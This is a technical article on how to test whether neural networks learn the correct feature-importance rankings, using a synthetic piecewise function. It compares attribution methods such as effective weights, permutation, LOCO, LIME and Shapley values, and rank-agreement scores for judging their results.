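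Slope times value can differ from a feature's actual contribution. One of Katakam's scores has the form sin(u) + v². If u = 0.5 and v = 0.6, the terms are 0.479 and 0.360, so u contributes more. Slope times value gives 0.439 for u and 0.720 for v, which reverses the order because it doubles any squared term. Koenen and Wright make the related objection that plain gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide an output into contributions.

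Tiny steps are also unreliable near a jump. With Katakam's step size, only one in 10,000 cases of the working function would straddle the boundary. In a sample of 1,000 cases, X6 would usually have a mean absolute gradient of zero, but a single straddling case would add about 11 to that mean at typical input values, compared with a mean of only 1.5 for X3, the highest-scoring input.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take larger steps. They restrict each input to a grid from 0 to 1 in 100 equal steps, then lower one input by one step and record how much the output changes. This needs no baseline, and the altered case always remains valid. On a similar grid from −1 to 1, the average absolute change in the working function would be about 0.030 for X3, 0.023 for X6 and 0.020 for X1. This order matches the one from the gradients of the blended function, and the method includes the effect of the switch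 without any blending.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply these interventions to the trained network. To get the true ranking, the tester has to apply them to the target function instead. Their target function labels each input yes or no, depending on whether a weighted sum of three sines exceeds 0.6. One step rarely changes this label, so it is better to measure the change in the sum.

The definition also affects which attribution method appears best. On the tabular data, plain gradients scored 0.980 for similarity to the truth, where 1 is a perfect match, and the next best of the six methods scored 0.784. Lowering an input by a hundredth of its range is almost the same as taking a gradient, so the gradient method had a built-in advantage.

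### Correlated inputs

The variance calculations so far assume independent inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that analysts can still estimate first-order and total effects for dependent inputs, but that the usual interpretation no longer holds. Shapley effects still add up to the total variance, but they do not distinguish interaction from dependence.

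Suppose X5 were an exact copy of X1. The total effect of X1 would fall from 1.333 to zero, because X5 would already determine X1. X1 and X5 would each have a first-order effect and a Shapley effect of 0.333, although the function never uses X5. Iooss and Prieur cite a general result that two inputs that determine each other exactly have equal Shapley effects. The target function's gradient with respect to X5 would still be zero.

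Many methods score an input by filling in the unknown inputs and averaging the output. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to fill them in. An observational calculation uses their correlation with the known inputs, which spreads importance to correlated inputs that the model does not use. An interventional calculation treats the known and unknown inputs as independent. Liu and colleagues recommend the interventional version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the observational version for questions about the data, such as which RNA features underlie the response to a drug. If the expert wants a correlated but unused input to count as irrelevant, the interventional version is the right one.

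The observational version requires the distribution of the unknown inputs given the known ones. On real data, analysts can only approximate it, but Liu and colleagues draw their inputs from distributions for which it is exact. One is the multivariate normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If group 2 has the known values x₂, then group 1 is also normally distributed, with

mean: μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(x₂ − μ₂)

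covariance: Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁

The plus sign in the paper's formula for the conditional covariance must be a minus. If two inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, knowing one reduces the variance of the other to 0.75, whereas the plus sign would raise it to 1.25.

The tester can use these distributions to compute the average output for any set of known inputs, and then use those averages to compute the first-order and Shapley effects. Liu and colleagues compute these effects for the trained model, so the tester again has to substitute the target function. An exact Shapley calculation covers every subset of the inputs, which means 64 subsets for six inputs and more than a million for 20.

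### Asking the expert the matching question

If someone simply asks an expert to rank the inputs by importance, the expert has to guess what the word means. A doctor may rank a rare condition highly because it is decisive for the patients who have it, while an average over all patients puts it near the bottom. A more specific question avoids the problem:

| Question for the expert | Definition | Highest in the working function |
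|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the outcome depend on when X6 is low? | active set | X1 and X2 |
| When X6 is low, which input changes the outcome most per unit? | coefficient | X1 |
| How much did each input add to this particular outcome? | coefficient times value | depends on the case |
| Across all cases, which input has the largest average effect per small change? | mean absolute gradient | X3 |
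| If you could learn only one input, which would improve your prediction most? | first-order effect | X3 |
| If you knew every input but one, which missing one would hurt your prediction most? | total effect | X6 |
| If inputs that act together share the credit equally, which explains most of the variation? | Shapley effect | X3 |

The last question is hard to answer from experience, so Shapley effects are a poor choice unless the expert already thinks in terms of variance.

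Some experts care mainly about extreme outcomes. Iooss and Prieur treat finding the inputs most responsible for outputs in a range of interest as a separate purpose. In the working function, 2·X3 + X4 can never exceed 3, so every label above 3 comes from the low region. An expert who worries only about those labels would be right to ignore X3, although it comes first in three of the four overall rankings. For such an expert, the designer should compute importance for those cases alone.

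The designer should fix the definition of importance before training begins and use it for the expert, the target function and the network. Otherwise the tester could choose whichever definition gives the result they want. Suppose the expert ranks X1 above X3 and a network reproduces the working function perfectly. The network's ranking of that pair matches the expert's by total effect but not by mean absolute gradient. If the expert was asked about average effects per small change, the error is in the target function, and the designer should move the boundary or change the coefficients until X1 has a larger mean absolute gradient than X3.

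## Reading the network's ranking

After training, the tester has to find out how much the network relies on each input. If the network consists of ReLU units, the tester can work out from its weights the exact formula it applies to each case. With any model, the tester can instead change the inputs and record how the predictions change. Most published methods do this, but they measure different things, and some rank the inputs wrongly even when the network has learned the working function perfectly.

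### The formula inside a ReLU network

For a given case, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its weighted sum forward, or off, with an output of zero. Removing the units that are off leaves a series of weighted sums, which combine into a single weighted sum of the inputs. Cases that switch on the same units form an activation region and share the same formula.

A network with three inputs and two layers of two units is enough to show the calculation:

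a = ReLU(X1 − X6) and b = ReLU(X3 + X6)

c = ReLU(2a − b) and d = ReLU(b − a)

output = 2c + 2d

Suppose X1 = 0.5, X3 = 0.2 and X6 = −0.8. The sum in unit a is 1.3, so a is on. The sum in b is −0.6, so b is off. Unit c then receives 2.6 and is on, while d receives −1.3 and is off. Without b and d, the output is 2c = 4a = 4·X1 − 4·X6 = 5.2. The coefficients 4, 0 and −4 are the effective weights of X1, X3 and X6.

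In a larger network, matrix multiplication does the same job:

D = W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀

W₀, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of successive layers. A₁ and A₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. In the example, W₂ is (2, 2). Removing d leaves (2, 0), and multiplying by the second layer's weights gives (4, −2). Removing b then leaves (4, 0), and multiplying by the first layer's weights gives (4, 0, −4). Most networks also have constants in their sums, and these add a constant to the formula.

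Raising X6 while X1 and X3 stay the same takes the case through other activation regions:

| X6 | Units that are on | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | a, c | 4·X1 − 4·X6 | 5.2 |
| 0 | a, b, c | 4·X1 − 2·X3 − 6·X6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | b, d | 2·X3 + 2·X6 | 2.0 |

This network has learned something like the working function. It uses X1 when X6 is low and X3 when X6 is high, with the right coefficients, but it also uses X6 everywhere, although X6 appears in neither formula. A good network for the full working function should have effective weights close to 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 in nearly all cases where X6 is low, and close to 0, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0 elsewhere.

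The effective weights are also the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which ordinary training software can compute. Averaging their absolute values over the test cases gives the network's mean absolute gradient, and averaging within one region of the target function gives the ranking for that region. The sample needs to be large because of the steep band at the boundary. If the band is 0.02 wide, it holds about ten of every 1,000 cases, and X6's average slope there is over 100, so those ten cases determine almost all of X6's score.

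### RENTT-FI: effects, contributions and averages

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, rewrite the whole network as a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one unit is on, and each path ends in a leaf that holds the effective weights of one activation region. A complete tree doubles in size with every ReLU unit, so their program, RENTT, builds only the branches that the data reach. Their feature-importance method, RENTT-FI, is based on this tree.

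Each input gets two scores. The effect, or effective weight, is how much the output changes per unit change in the input. The contribution is the effect multiplied by the input's value. In the small network at X6 = −0.8, X1 and X6 have effects of equal size, but X1 contributes 2.0 and X6 contributes 3.2. The effect corresponds to the input's coefficient in the target function, and the contribution corresponds to that coefficient times the input's value, so the tester can compare them directly.

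Both scores are available at three levels. A local score describes one case. A regional score describes one activation region. Within a region, the effect is the same for every case, and the contribution is the average of the cases' absolute contributions. The method reports the direction separately. A global score is the average of the regional scores.

The global average counts every activation region equally, however few cases it contains. Suppose a network reproduces the working function but divides the low region into six activation regions and the rest into two. X1 then has a global effect of 4 × 6/8 = 3, and X3 has one of 2 × 2/8 = 0.5. Averaging over cases instead reverses the order, with 1.0 for X1 and 1.5 for X3. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different global rankings, because adding two identical units whose outputs cancel can split an activation region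 without changing the predictions.

The global effect also combines signed effects, so opposite effects cancel. For a network that computes |x| with one activation region on each side of zero, the effects are −1 and 1, and the formula gives a global effect of zero for x, the network's only input. Averaging absolute effective weights over cases avoids both problems.

### Tests on functions with known answers

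Monke and colleagues trained small networks on two simple functions, and the networks learned both almost perfectly. For the first function, |x|, RENTT-FI returned the expected effects, −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Local Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, differed from RENTT-FI's contributions by a constant 0.5. The average of |x| was 0.5, so the two methods differed only in their baseline.

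The second function was 4·x0 + x1 + 0.001·x2. RENTT-FI gave x0 a global effect of 4 and a global contribution of 0.39, which is close to 4 times x0's average value of 0.1. Monke and colleagues compared the contributions with Shapley effects and with SAGE, a related method that divides a model's predictive power among its inputs. All three methods put the inputs in the right order, but the sizes differed:

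| Input | Coefficient | Shapley effect | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 4 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| x1 | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 |
| x2 | 0.001 | 0.000013 | 0.000035 |

The paper counts this against the two methods because they underestimate every input and give x0 too large a share. But Shapley effects divide variance, which grows with the square of the coefficient. If the inputs vary equally, x0 should score 16 times as much as x1, and the measured ratio is about 17. For these two inputs, the Shapley effects are therefore close to correct as measures of relative contribution to variance.

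The main objection to calling RENTT-FI's scores the ground truth is that it assumes importance means effect or contribution, even though the effective weights are exact facts about the network. Monke and colleagues concede that "importance" has several interpretations and that comparing other methods with RENTT-FI can favour the interpretation the researchers prefer. A tester who has defined importance as the total effect should not count disagreement with RENTT-FI against a method.

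The same caution applies to their results on real data, where the local methods differed from RENTT-FI by more than 150% on every dataset and by up to about 10,400% in classification. Some of the difference may come from units, because RENTT-FI describes the score before the network's last step turns it into a probability. Rankings are less sensitive to this. On five of eight datasets, including the linear function, RENTT-FI's global rankings largely agreed with those from Shapley effects and SAGE. The rankings were almost unrelated for California house prices and car evaluations, and tended to run in opposite directions for forest cover types. Weighting activation regions equally may have contributed to these disagreements, but the paper does not test this.

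Another of their tests applied each of the usual methods to a network and its equivalent tree. The two models make the same predictions, so a method that uses only predictions should give them the same scores. On several classification datasets, BreakDown, a local method that fixes the inputs one after another, gave the two models scores that differed by more than 200%. Such differences can come only from random sampling or the software.

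RENTT would need an extrapolated 31 to 630 GB of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden units. The largest network in the importance experiments had 64 units in its first hidden layer and 32 in its second. The method is exact only for networks made of linear pieces, and the current program handles only fully connected ones. A new case can also fall in an activation region missing from the tree because no earlier case reached it. These limits matter little for the working function, which a small network can learn. A tester who needs only averages can also compute the gradient for each case without building the tree.

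### Older rankings from the weights

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) describes two earlier ways to rank inputs using a network's weights, by Garson (1991) and Olden (2004). Both use the weights of the connections that lead from an input to the output. Olden's method multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, and it did better than Garson's in various simulations.

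Neither method considers which units are on, since that depends on the case as well as the weights. Olden's sum equals the effective weights the network would have if every unit were on. Extended to the two layers of the small network above, it gives X1 a score of 2, X3 a score of 0 and X6 a score of −2. X3 appears to be unused, although its effective weight is 2 when X6 is high. Similarly, if a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), Olden's method gives x a score of 1 − 1 = 0. A function with regions exposes this fault because different units are on in different regions.

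Greenwell and colleagues proposed a method that uses predictions instead. For each value of an input, the method sets the input to that value in every case and averages the predictions. The averages form a curve called a partial dependence plot. The input's importance score is the standard deviation of this curve, so an input with a flat curve scores zero. They tested the method on 1,000 cases generated from 1 + 3·X1 − 5·X2 plus a little noise, and X2 scored 1.65 times as much as X1, against a true ratio of 1.67.

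With independent inputs, this score is the square root of the first-order effect, so it misses the switch in the working function. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge that partial dependence plots can mislead when inputs interact strongly.

### Shuffling one input

Permutation importance is one of the most widely used methods. The tester shuffles one input's values among the cases, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the average loss rises:

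ν_j = (average loss with input j shuffled) − (average loss on the original cases)

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score is exactly twice the total effect if the loss is the squared error, the inputs are independent and the model predicts perfectly. For the working function, X6 should score 2.75, X1 2.67 and X3 2.00. X6 and X1 are so close that a small sample could reverse their order, so the tester should repeat the shuffle several times.

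When the network is imperfect, measuring the loss against the labels can hide the fault the test is meant to find. For example, a network that misses the switch might use 2·X3 + X4 everywhere. It wrongly relies on X3 in the low region, but shuffling X3 there does not raise the loss, because the predictions were already unrelated to the labels. X3 therefore scores zero in the low region and 2.00 overall, the same as for a perfect network.

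The tester can avoid this by comparing the new predictions with the network's original ones. The network predicts these perfectly by definition, so the score is twice the network's total effect, whatever it has learned. X3 then scores 2.67 in the low region, which makes the fault obvious. To read the ranking inside a region, the tester should shuffle values only among cases from that region.

A second problem is that shuffling an input that is correlated with others can create impossible cases, such as children who have retired or people who finished school before they were born. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between 0 and 1 that have a correlation of 0.95. The original cases lie close to a diagonal line, but after one input is shuffled, many lie far from it. The network was not trained on cases there, so the importance score depends partly on extrapolation. Shapley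 values have the same problem because calculating them also mixes values from different cases. In the working function, the inputs are independent and every combination can occur, so shuffling does not cause this problem.

For correlated inputs, the paper proposes restricted versions. One version predicts the input from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, which keeps the new values plausible. Some can still fall outside the input's range, so the method first converts each input to a bell-curve scale and converts it back afterward. The new cases then follow the same distribution as the old ones if the bell-curve model of the correlations (a Gaussian copula) is correct. The authors report that restricted measures identify the important inputs much better than unrestricted ones.

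Restricting the shuffle also limits the score to the information that an input adds to the others. If X5 were almost a copy of X1, both would score near zero, as they do by total effect, even if the network relied heavily on one of them. An unrestricted shuffle would show which one the network used, but only from predictions for cases unlike any in training. A designer who controls the data can make the unrestricted shuffle reliable by including some cases in which the two inputs differ.

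Another proposed measure divides an input's range into short intervals and compares the predictions at the two ends of each case's interval. This changes each case's input value only slightly, but the score depends on the number of intervals, especially for a switch. With ten intervals, the working function gives scores of 0.37 for X6, 0.08 for X1 and 0.06 for X3. Doubling the number of intervals would halve X6's score but divide the other two by four.

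### Leaving an input out and refitting

In LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", the analyst fits one model with all the inputs and another without input j. The importance of j is the difference in how well the two models predict. With squared error, independent inputs, noise-free labels and ideal models, this difference equals the total effect, which is half the permutation score.

The main drawback of LOCO is that it scores new models. If the analyst fits them to the labels, the score measures how useful the input is for predicting the label, not how the trained network uses it. X6's score would be no lower if the network ignored the switch. Fitting the new models to the network's predictions instead makes the scores describe what the network does. Amoukou and Brunel do this with boosted decision trees. The method requires one extra model per input, and any errors in these models affect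 the scores.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME explains one case at a time. It generates random cases, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those predictions, giving more influence to cases near the one being explained. The coefficients of that sum are the importance scores.

The result depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose the case lies in the low region of the working function. In a very narrow neighbourhood, every generated case is also in the low region, and LIME recovers the coefficients 4 for X1 and 1 for X2. In a very wide neighbourhood, LIME fits a single sum to the whole function, and wherever the case lies, the coefficients become 1 for X1 and 1.5 for X3. X3 then ranks first, even though the function does not use it in the low region.

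Monke and colleagues found the same dependence for |x|, where LIME's scores formed plateaus under some settings and a smooth S-shaped curve under others. When Amoukou and Brunel applied LIME to a model of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 inputs, halving the width changed the sign of a fifth of the coefficients. They also tested a function with a different formula in each of two regions, and LIME gave X1 and X3 nonzero scores even though their coefficients were zero in both formulas. The right width is unknown on real data. In a synthetic test, the tester could find a width that works, but choosing it by its agreement with the true ranking would defeat the purpose of the test.

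### Why local Shapley values credit unused inputs

A local Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction changes when an input's value becomes known. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the case's input values one at a time, and averages each input's change over every possible order. Amoukou and Brunel prove that these values can give credit to an input that is not used in the current region, even when the calculation is exact and the inputs are independent.

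It is easy to derive for their first-order function, which equals X1 + X2 if X6 is negative and X3 + X4 otherwise. Take a case in which X6 is negative and the inputs have the values x1 to x6. Before X6 is known, either formula could apply with a probability of one half, so learning x1 changes the expected output by 0.5·x1. Once X6 is known, learning x1 changes it by the full x1. X6 comes before X1 in half of all orders, so X1 receives

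½ × 0.5·x1 + ½ × x1 = 0.75·x1

Learning x3 changes the expected output by 0.5·x3 if X6 is still unknown, and by nothing afterwards. X3 therefore receives

½ × 0.5·x3 + ½ × 0 = 0.25·x3

The model does not use X3 in this case, but when x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.9, X3 (0.225) ranks higher than X1 (0.15).

More generally, let an input have the coefficient a in a region that holds a share p of the cases, and a coefficient of zero in the other. If its mean is zero, it receives a·x·(1 + p)/2 inside that region and a·x·p/2 outside it. In the low region of the working function, p is 0.25 for X1 and X2 and 0.75 for X3 and X4:

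| Input | Coefficient in the low region | Local Shapley value | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 2.5·x1 | 1.25 |
| X2 | 1 | 0.625·x2 | 0.31 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.75·x3 | 0.38 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.375·x4 | 0.19 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a perfect network and an exact calculation, X3 ranks above X2. A tester who compared this with the true ranking for the region would conclude that the network had learned the wrong inputs. The problem gets worse as the region gets rarer. In a very rare region, the calculation credits the inputs in use with about half their real contribution, and the other formula's inputs with about half of what they would contribute if that formula applied.

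The value for X3 correctly describes how learning x3 changes the expected prediction for someone who may not yet know X6. It is wrong only if it is read as showing which inputs the model used in this case. X5, which the function never uses, correctly gets zero.

The proof covers only functions whose regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Amoukou and Brunel also apply the conclusion to ReLU networks, whose activation regions usually have slanted edges, such as X1 − X6 = 0 in the small network above. The argument about unknown switches suggests that the conclusion holds for these networks too.

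A tester who knows the regions can easily fix this by drawing all the background cases from the same region as the case under study. Background cases supply the values of the unknown inputs when a Shapley value is calculated, so the other region's formula is never used. In the low region, X1 then gets 4·x1, X2 gets x2 and X3 gets nothing.

### R-LOCO and the measured error rates

R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's own method, is a regional version of LOCO. It works in four steps:

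1. Fit one model with all the inputs and one without each input.
2. For every case, list how much the error grows when each input is missing.
3. Group the cases whose lists are similar.
4. Average the lists within each group and use the averages as the scores for every case in it.

The lists separate the regions well. In the first-order function, cases with a negative X6 have positive entries for X1 and X2 and zeros for X3 and X4, while the other cases have the reverse. A decision tree trained to predict the groups made its first split at X6 = 0, the true boundary. Grouping the cases by their input values instead produced a tree that split first on X5, which the function never uses.

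They proved that if a group lies entirely within one region, its scores for the inputs that do not define the regions depend only on that region's formula. If the group includes cases from other regions, those cases distort the scores in proportion to their share of the group. A new case joins the group whose members are nearest. As printed, the rule sums the distances to all the members, which would favour small groups, so the intended measure is presumably the average distance.

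They tested the methods on the three piecewise functions described earlier. No neural network was involved. LIME and the Shapley values explained the formula itself, so every mistake came from the measurement. The true-positive rate is the share of the inputs used in a case that the method placed at the top of its ranking, leaving out the switches. The results cover 50 runs:

| Method | First-order | Second-order | With interactions |
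|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, grouping by input values | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Local Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

LOCO produces one ranking for all cases, in which X1 to X4 tie. Any two of them are right half the time on average, which explains LOCO's first-order rate of 0.50. LIME with a wide neighbourhood also gives the four inputs equal coefficients, which would explain its rate of about 0.5.

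The rate of 0.41 for Shapley values is harder to understand. In the derivation above, a used input receives 0.75 times its value and an unused one receives 0.25 times its value. X1 therefore ranks above X3 unless x3 is more than three times as large as x1 in absolute value, which happens in one case out of six. Exact Shapley values should reach a true-positive rate of about 0.80 when both used inputs are counted. The reported 0.41 is hardly better than the 0.40 expected from a random choice.

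The paper's appendix does not explain this gap. It states that the Shapley values came from the exact calculation in the SHAP software library, so approximation should not be the cause. Leaving out X6 does not explain the gap either, because the figure of 0.80 also leaves it out. The experiment may contain an error, or its set-up may differ in a way the paper does not describe. The theorem does not depend on the experiment, and Shapley values do assign importance to unused inputs. However, the table probably exaggerates how often this spoils the ranking for the first-order function.

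R-LOCO's advantage also depends on whether the tester already knows the regions. Finding them is most of the difficulty, since R-LOCO's results are near-perfect when it is given the true regions. In a test with a hand-written function, the tester knows the regions and can skip the grouping. Applying ordinary LOCO, permutation or effective weights to each region separately will then work as well. Grouping is still useful if the network may have put the boundary in the wrong place, because it can reveal the regions the network actually uses.

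### Matching the method to the definition

Suppose a network has learned the working function almost perfectly, with a narrow, steep band at X6 = −0.5. With enough cases, the methods that score inputs over the whole dataset would return these rankings:

| Method | Definition it matches | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute effective weights, averaged over cases | mean absolute gradient | X3, X6, X1, X4, X2 |
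| Spread of the partial dependence curve | first-order effect | X3, X1, X4, X2 |
| Permutation | total effect | X6, X1, X3, X4, X2 |
| LOCO | total effect | X6, X1, X3, X4, X2 |
| Absolute local Shapley values, averaged over cases | none exactly | X3, X1, X6, X4, X2 |

In the last row, the average size of the Shapley values for each of X1 to X4 happens to be exactly half the mean absolute gradient. The credit that X3 wrongly receives in the low region makes up for the credit it loses in the other region, and the same is true of the other three inputs. An overall ranking from Shapley values can therefore look right while the ranking in the low region is wrong, so the tester should always check the regions separately.

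For a ReLU network and a definition based on gradients, effective weights are the best choice because they need no background cases, neighbourhood or refitted models. For a definition based on total effects, the tester should shuffle the inputs and compare the results with the network's own predictions. The tester can check the chosen method with little effort by first applying it to the target function. A method that does not return the true ranking there cannot give a fair reading of the network.

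## Scoring the agreement between two rankings

A tester needs a rule for deciding whether the true ranking and the measured ranking agree. Several standard scores exist, but each leaves out something that matters in this test. Chance and random variation between training runs also affect the result, so the tester should choose the score, the number of runs and the pass mark before training any network.

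### Comparing whole rankings

Spearman's coefficient compares each input's position in one ranking with its position in the other. For n inputs without ties, if d_i is the difference between the two positions of input i,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for random ones. It is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of positions, with tied inputs each given the average of the positions they share.

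Suppose a network has learned the working function perfectly, but the tester computes the true ranking from mean absolute gradients and reads the network by total effect:

| Input | Position by mean absolute gradient | Position by total effect | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| X3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| X4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| X5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| X6 | 5.5 | 1 | 20.25 |

Spearman's coefficient is only 0.23, so even a perfect network fails the check, because the two rankings define importance differently. Most of the disagreement comes from the switch, X6, and without it the coefficient is 0.90.

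Even when both rankings are based on gradients, a well-trained network scores only 0.55 if the tester sets the true gradient of X6 to zero instead of 1.125, its value under the blended function.

Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of inputs. If the rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

where P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. The two rankings in the table agree on nine pairs, disagree on five and have one tie, so τ_b is 0.28. *MCIR* (2026) uses 1 − τ_b to measure how far a ranking shifts as the inputs become more redundant. For TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for tree models, this rose from 0 without redundancy to 1.33 at the highest level. A value above 1 means that more pairs reversed than kept their order.

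Neither coefficient depends on how far apart the scores are or where in the list a mistake occurs. With six inputs, swapping the top two gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.94, and so does swapping the bottom two. When inputs are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, wrong signs don't affect either coefficient, so a network that computed −4·X1 − X2 in the low region would get a perfect score there.

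### Ties among unused inputs

Rankings within a region leave out X6. Where X6 is low, the true order is X1, then X2, then a three-way tie between X3, X4 and X5. A trained network rarely gives an unused input a score of exactly zero, so its ranking puts those three in an arbitrary order. Even if it ranks X1 and X2 correctly, Spearman's coefficient then cannot exceed 0.89, and Kendall's cannot exceed 0.84.

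This effect probably explains an odd result in an early study of this kind. Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, divided 256 simulated features into eight blocks, which could represent eight data sources, and wrote six target functions that gave the blocks known importances. Most of their methods had average Spearman coefficients above 0.8 with the true rankings. But a method that scored each block by its most important feature got only 0.58 on two of the functions.

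In those two functions, the largest coefficient is the same in each of seven blocks and the eighth block is unused, so the true ranking is a seven-way tie followed by the unused block. A ranking without ties can score at most 0.58, which it does if it puts the unused block last, so the method apparently made no mistake. Jenul and colleagues warn that ties make the rank correlation unrepresentative, but they name a different function, probably by mistake, since its coefficients all differ.

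The simplest remedy is to count every score below a stated tolerance as zero, so that negligible inputs tie in both rankings. The tolerance should be well below the smallest coefficient in use, which is 1 in both regions of the working function. Alternatively, the tester can count only the pairs that are not tied in the true ranking, which are seven of the ten pairs in each region. Jenul and colleagues treated two blocks as tied unless the difference between their scores across training runs was statistically significant.

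### The top of the list, and used against unused inputs

Top-k overlap is the share of the first k inputs that two rankings have in common. A variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either top k, so two lists of five with three inputs in common score 3/7. The natural choice of k is the size of the active set. Neither version depends on the order within the top k or on how the remaining inputs are ranked.

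*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) shows how much the choice of agreement measure can matter. Balfaqih and Arief trained six types of model to predict from 47 features whether medical shipments travelled by air or by surface transport, and ranked the features by Shapley values. Spearman's coefficient between the models' average rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most features had little importance in every model. The average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44.

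Having many features of negligible importance can also lower the coefficient. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained each model, the two types of tree ensemble had coefficients of 0.76 to 0.79 between runs, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression, because their features with near-zero importance kept changing rank. Yet the tree ensembles had the most stable sets of top five features, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80.

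If the main question is whether the network separates used inputs from unused ones, the area under the precision-recall curve measures this directly. A common way to compute the area is to go down the measured ranking, note at each used input the share of inputs so far that are used, and average these shares. In the low region, the order X3, X1, X4, X2, X5 puts the used inputs X1 and X2 second and fourth, so the shares are 1/2 and 2/4 and the area is 0.50. The area is 1 whenever all the used inputs come first, whatever their order, and ties among unused inputs then make no difference.

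Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) use this area in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*. In one of their examples, the label is X1 + X2 plus noise. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and three unused inputs each have a correlation of 0.8 with both of them. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, a random forest's importance scores rank all three unused inputs above X1 and X2, which would give an area of 0.33, the lowest possible here. Each unused input has a correlation of 0.92 with X1 + X2, compared with 0.87 for X1 or X2 alone.

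### Agreement in size

Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement in order or in size. It has the form

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between paired scores and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were paired at random. The ordinal version compares ranks, and the interval version compares the scores themselves using squared differences. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value means that the paired scores differ more than random pairs would.

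For the linear function 4·x0 + x1 + 0.001·x2, Monke and colleagues found an ordinal alpha of 1.000 between Shapley effects and RENTT-FI's contributions, but an interval alpha of 0.112. With SAGE in place of Shapley effects, the figures were 1.000 and 0.104. In both comparisons, the two methods rank the features in the same order but score them in different units. On wine-quality data, the ordinal alpha between Shapley effects and RENTT-FI was 0.83 and the interval alpha was −0.50.

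The interval alpha can therefore be low only because the two sets of scores use different units. On the working function, a perfect network's permutation scores are double its total effects, yet the interval alpha between the two is 0.62. Dividing each set of scores by its sum raises the alpha to 1. The interval version is useful when an expert has given numerical weights, provided the weights and the network's scores use the same definition of importance and the same scale.

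### A perfect score without any regions

Consider a network that ignores X6 and computes

X1 + 0.25·X2 + 1.5·X3 + 0.75·X4

for every case. Each coefficient is the target function's coefficient averaged over both regions. The network's mean absolute gradients are therefore 1, 0.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0 and 0, exactly the values that the formula gives for the working function when the jump is left out. Its first-order effects are exactly right too. Every overall score based on these definitions is perfect, including the interval alpha.

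But the network has learned no regions. Its output has a variance of (1 + 0.0625 + 2.25 + 0.5625)/3 = 1.292, compared with 2.667 for the label, so it explains only 48% of the variance. No model that ignores X6 can do better. Scoring each region separately exposes the failure:

| Score | All cases | X6 below −0.5 | Elsewhere | Best possible in a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's coefficient | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
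| Kendall's τ_b | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Top-k overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision-recall area | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Here k is the number of used inputs, which is four for all cases and two in each region. The last column assumes the measured ranking has no ties.

An overall ranking by total effect would also show that this network is wrong, because X6 should rank first but scores zero. However, Spearman's coefficient would be 0.23, the same as for the perfect network measured by the wrong definition, so the reader couldn't tell from the coefficient alone whether the network or the comparison was bad. Scores within regions are much easier to interpret, since every definition that averages over a region gives the same true order there.

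### What chance can produce

Four inputs have 24 possible orders, so a random order of X1 to X4 has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true one. Three other orders differ from the true one only by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.8, one random order in six would therefore pass. With six inputs, only 21 of the 720 orders, or about 3%, reach 0.8.

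*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranks four versions of a model. With four items, the coefficient can take only 11 values, and the paper reports that even the average over three pairs of training runs falls below −0.33 in about 27% of cases if the rankings are random. The paper therefore does not treat a negative average as evidence of opposite rankings.

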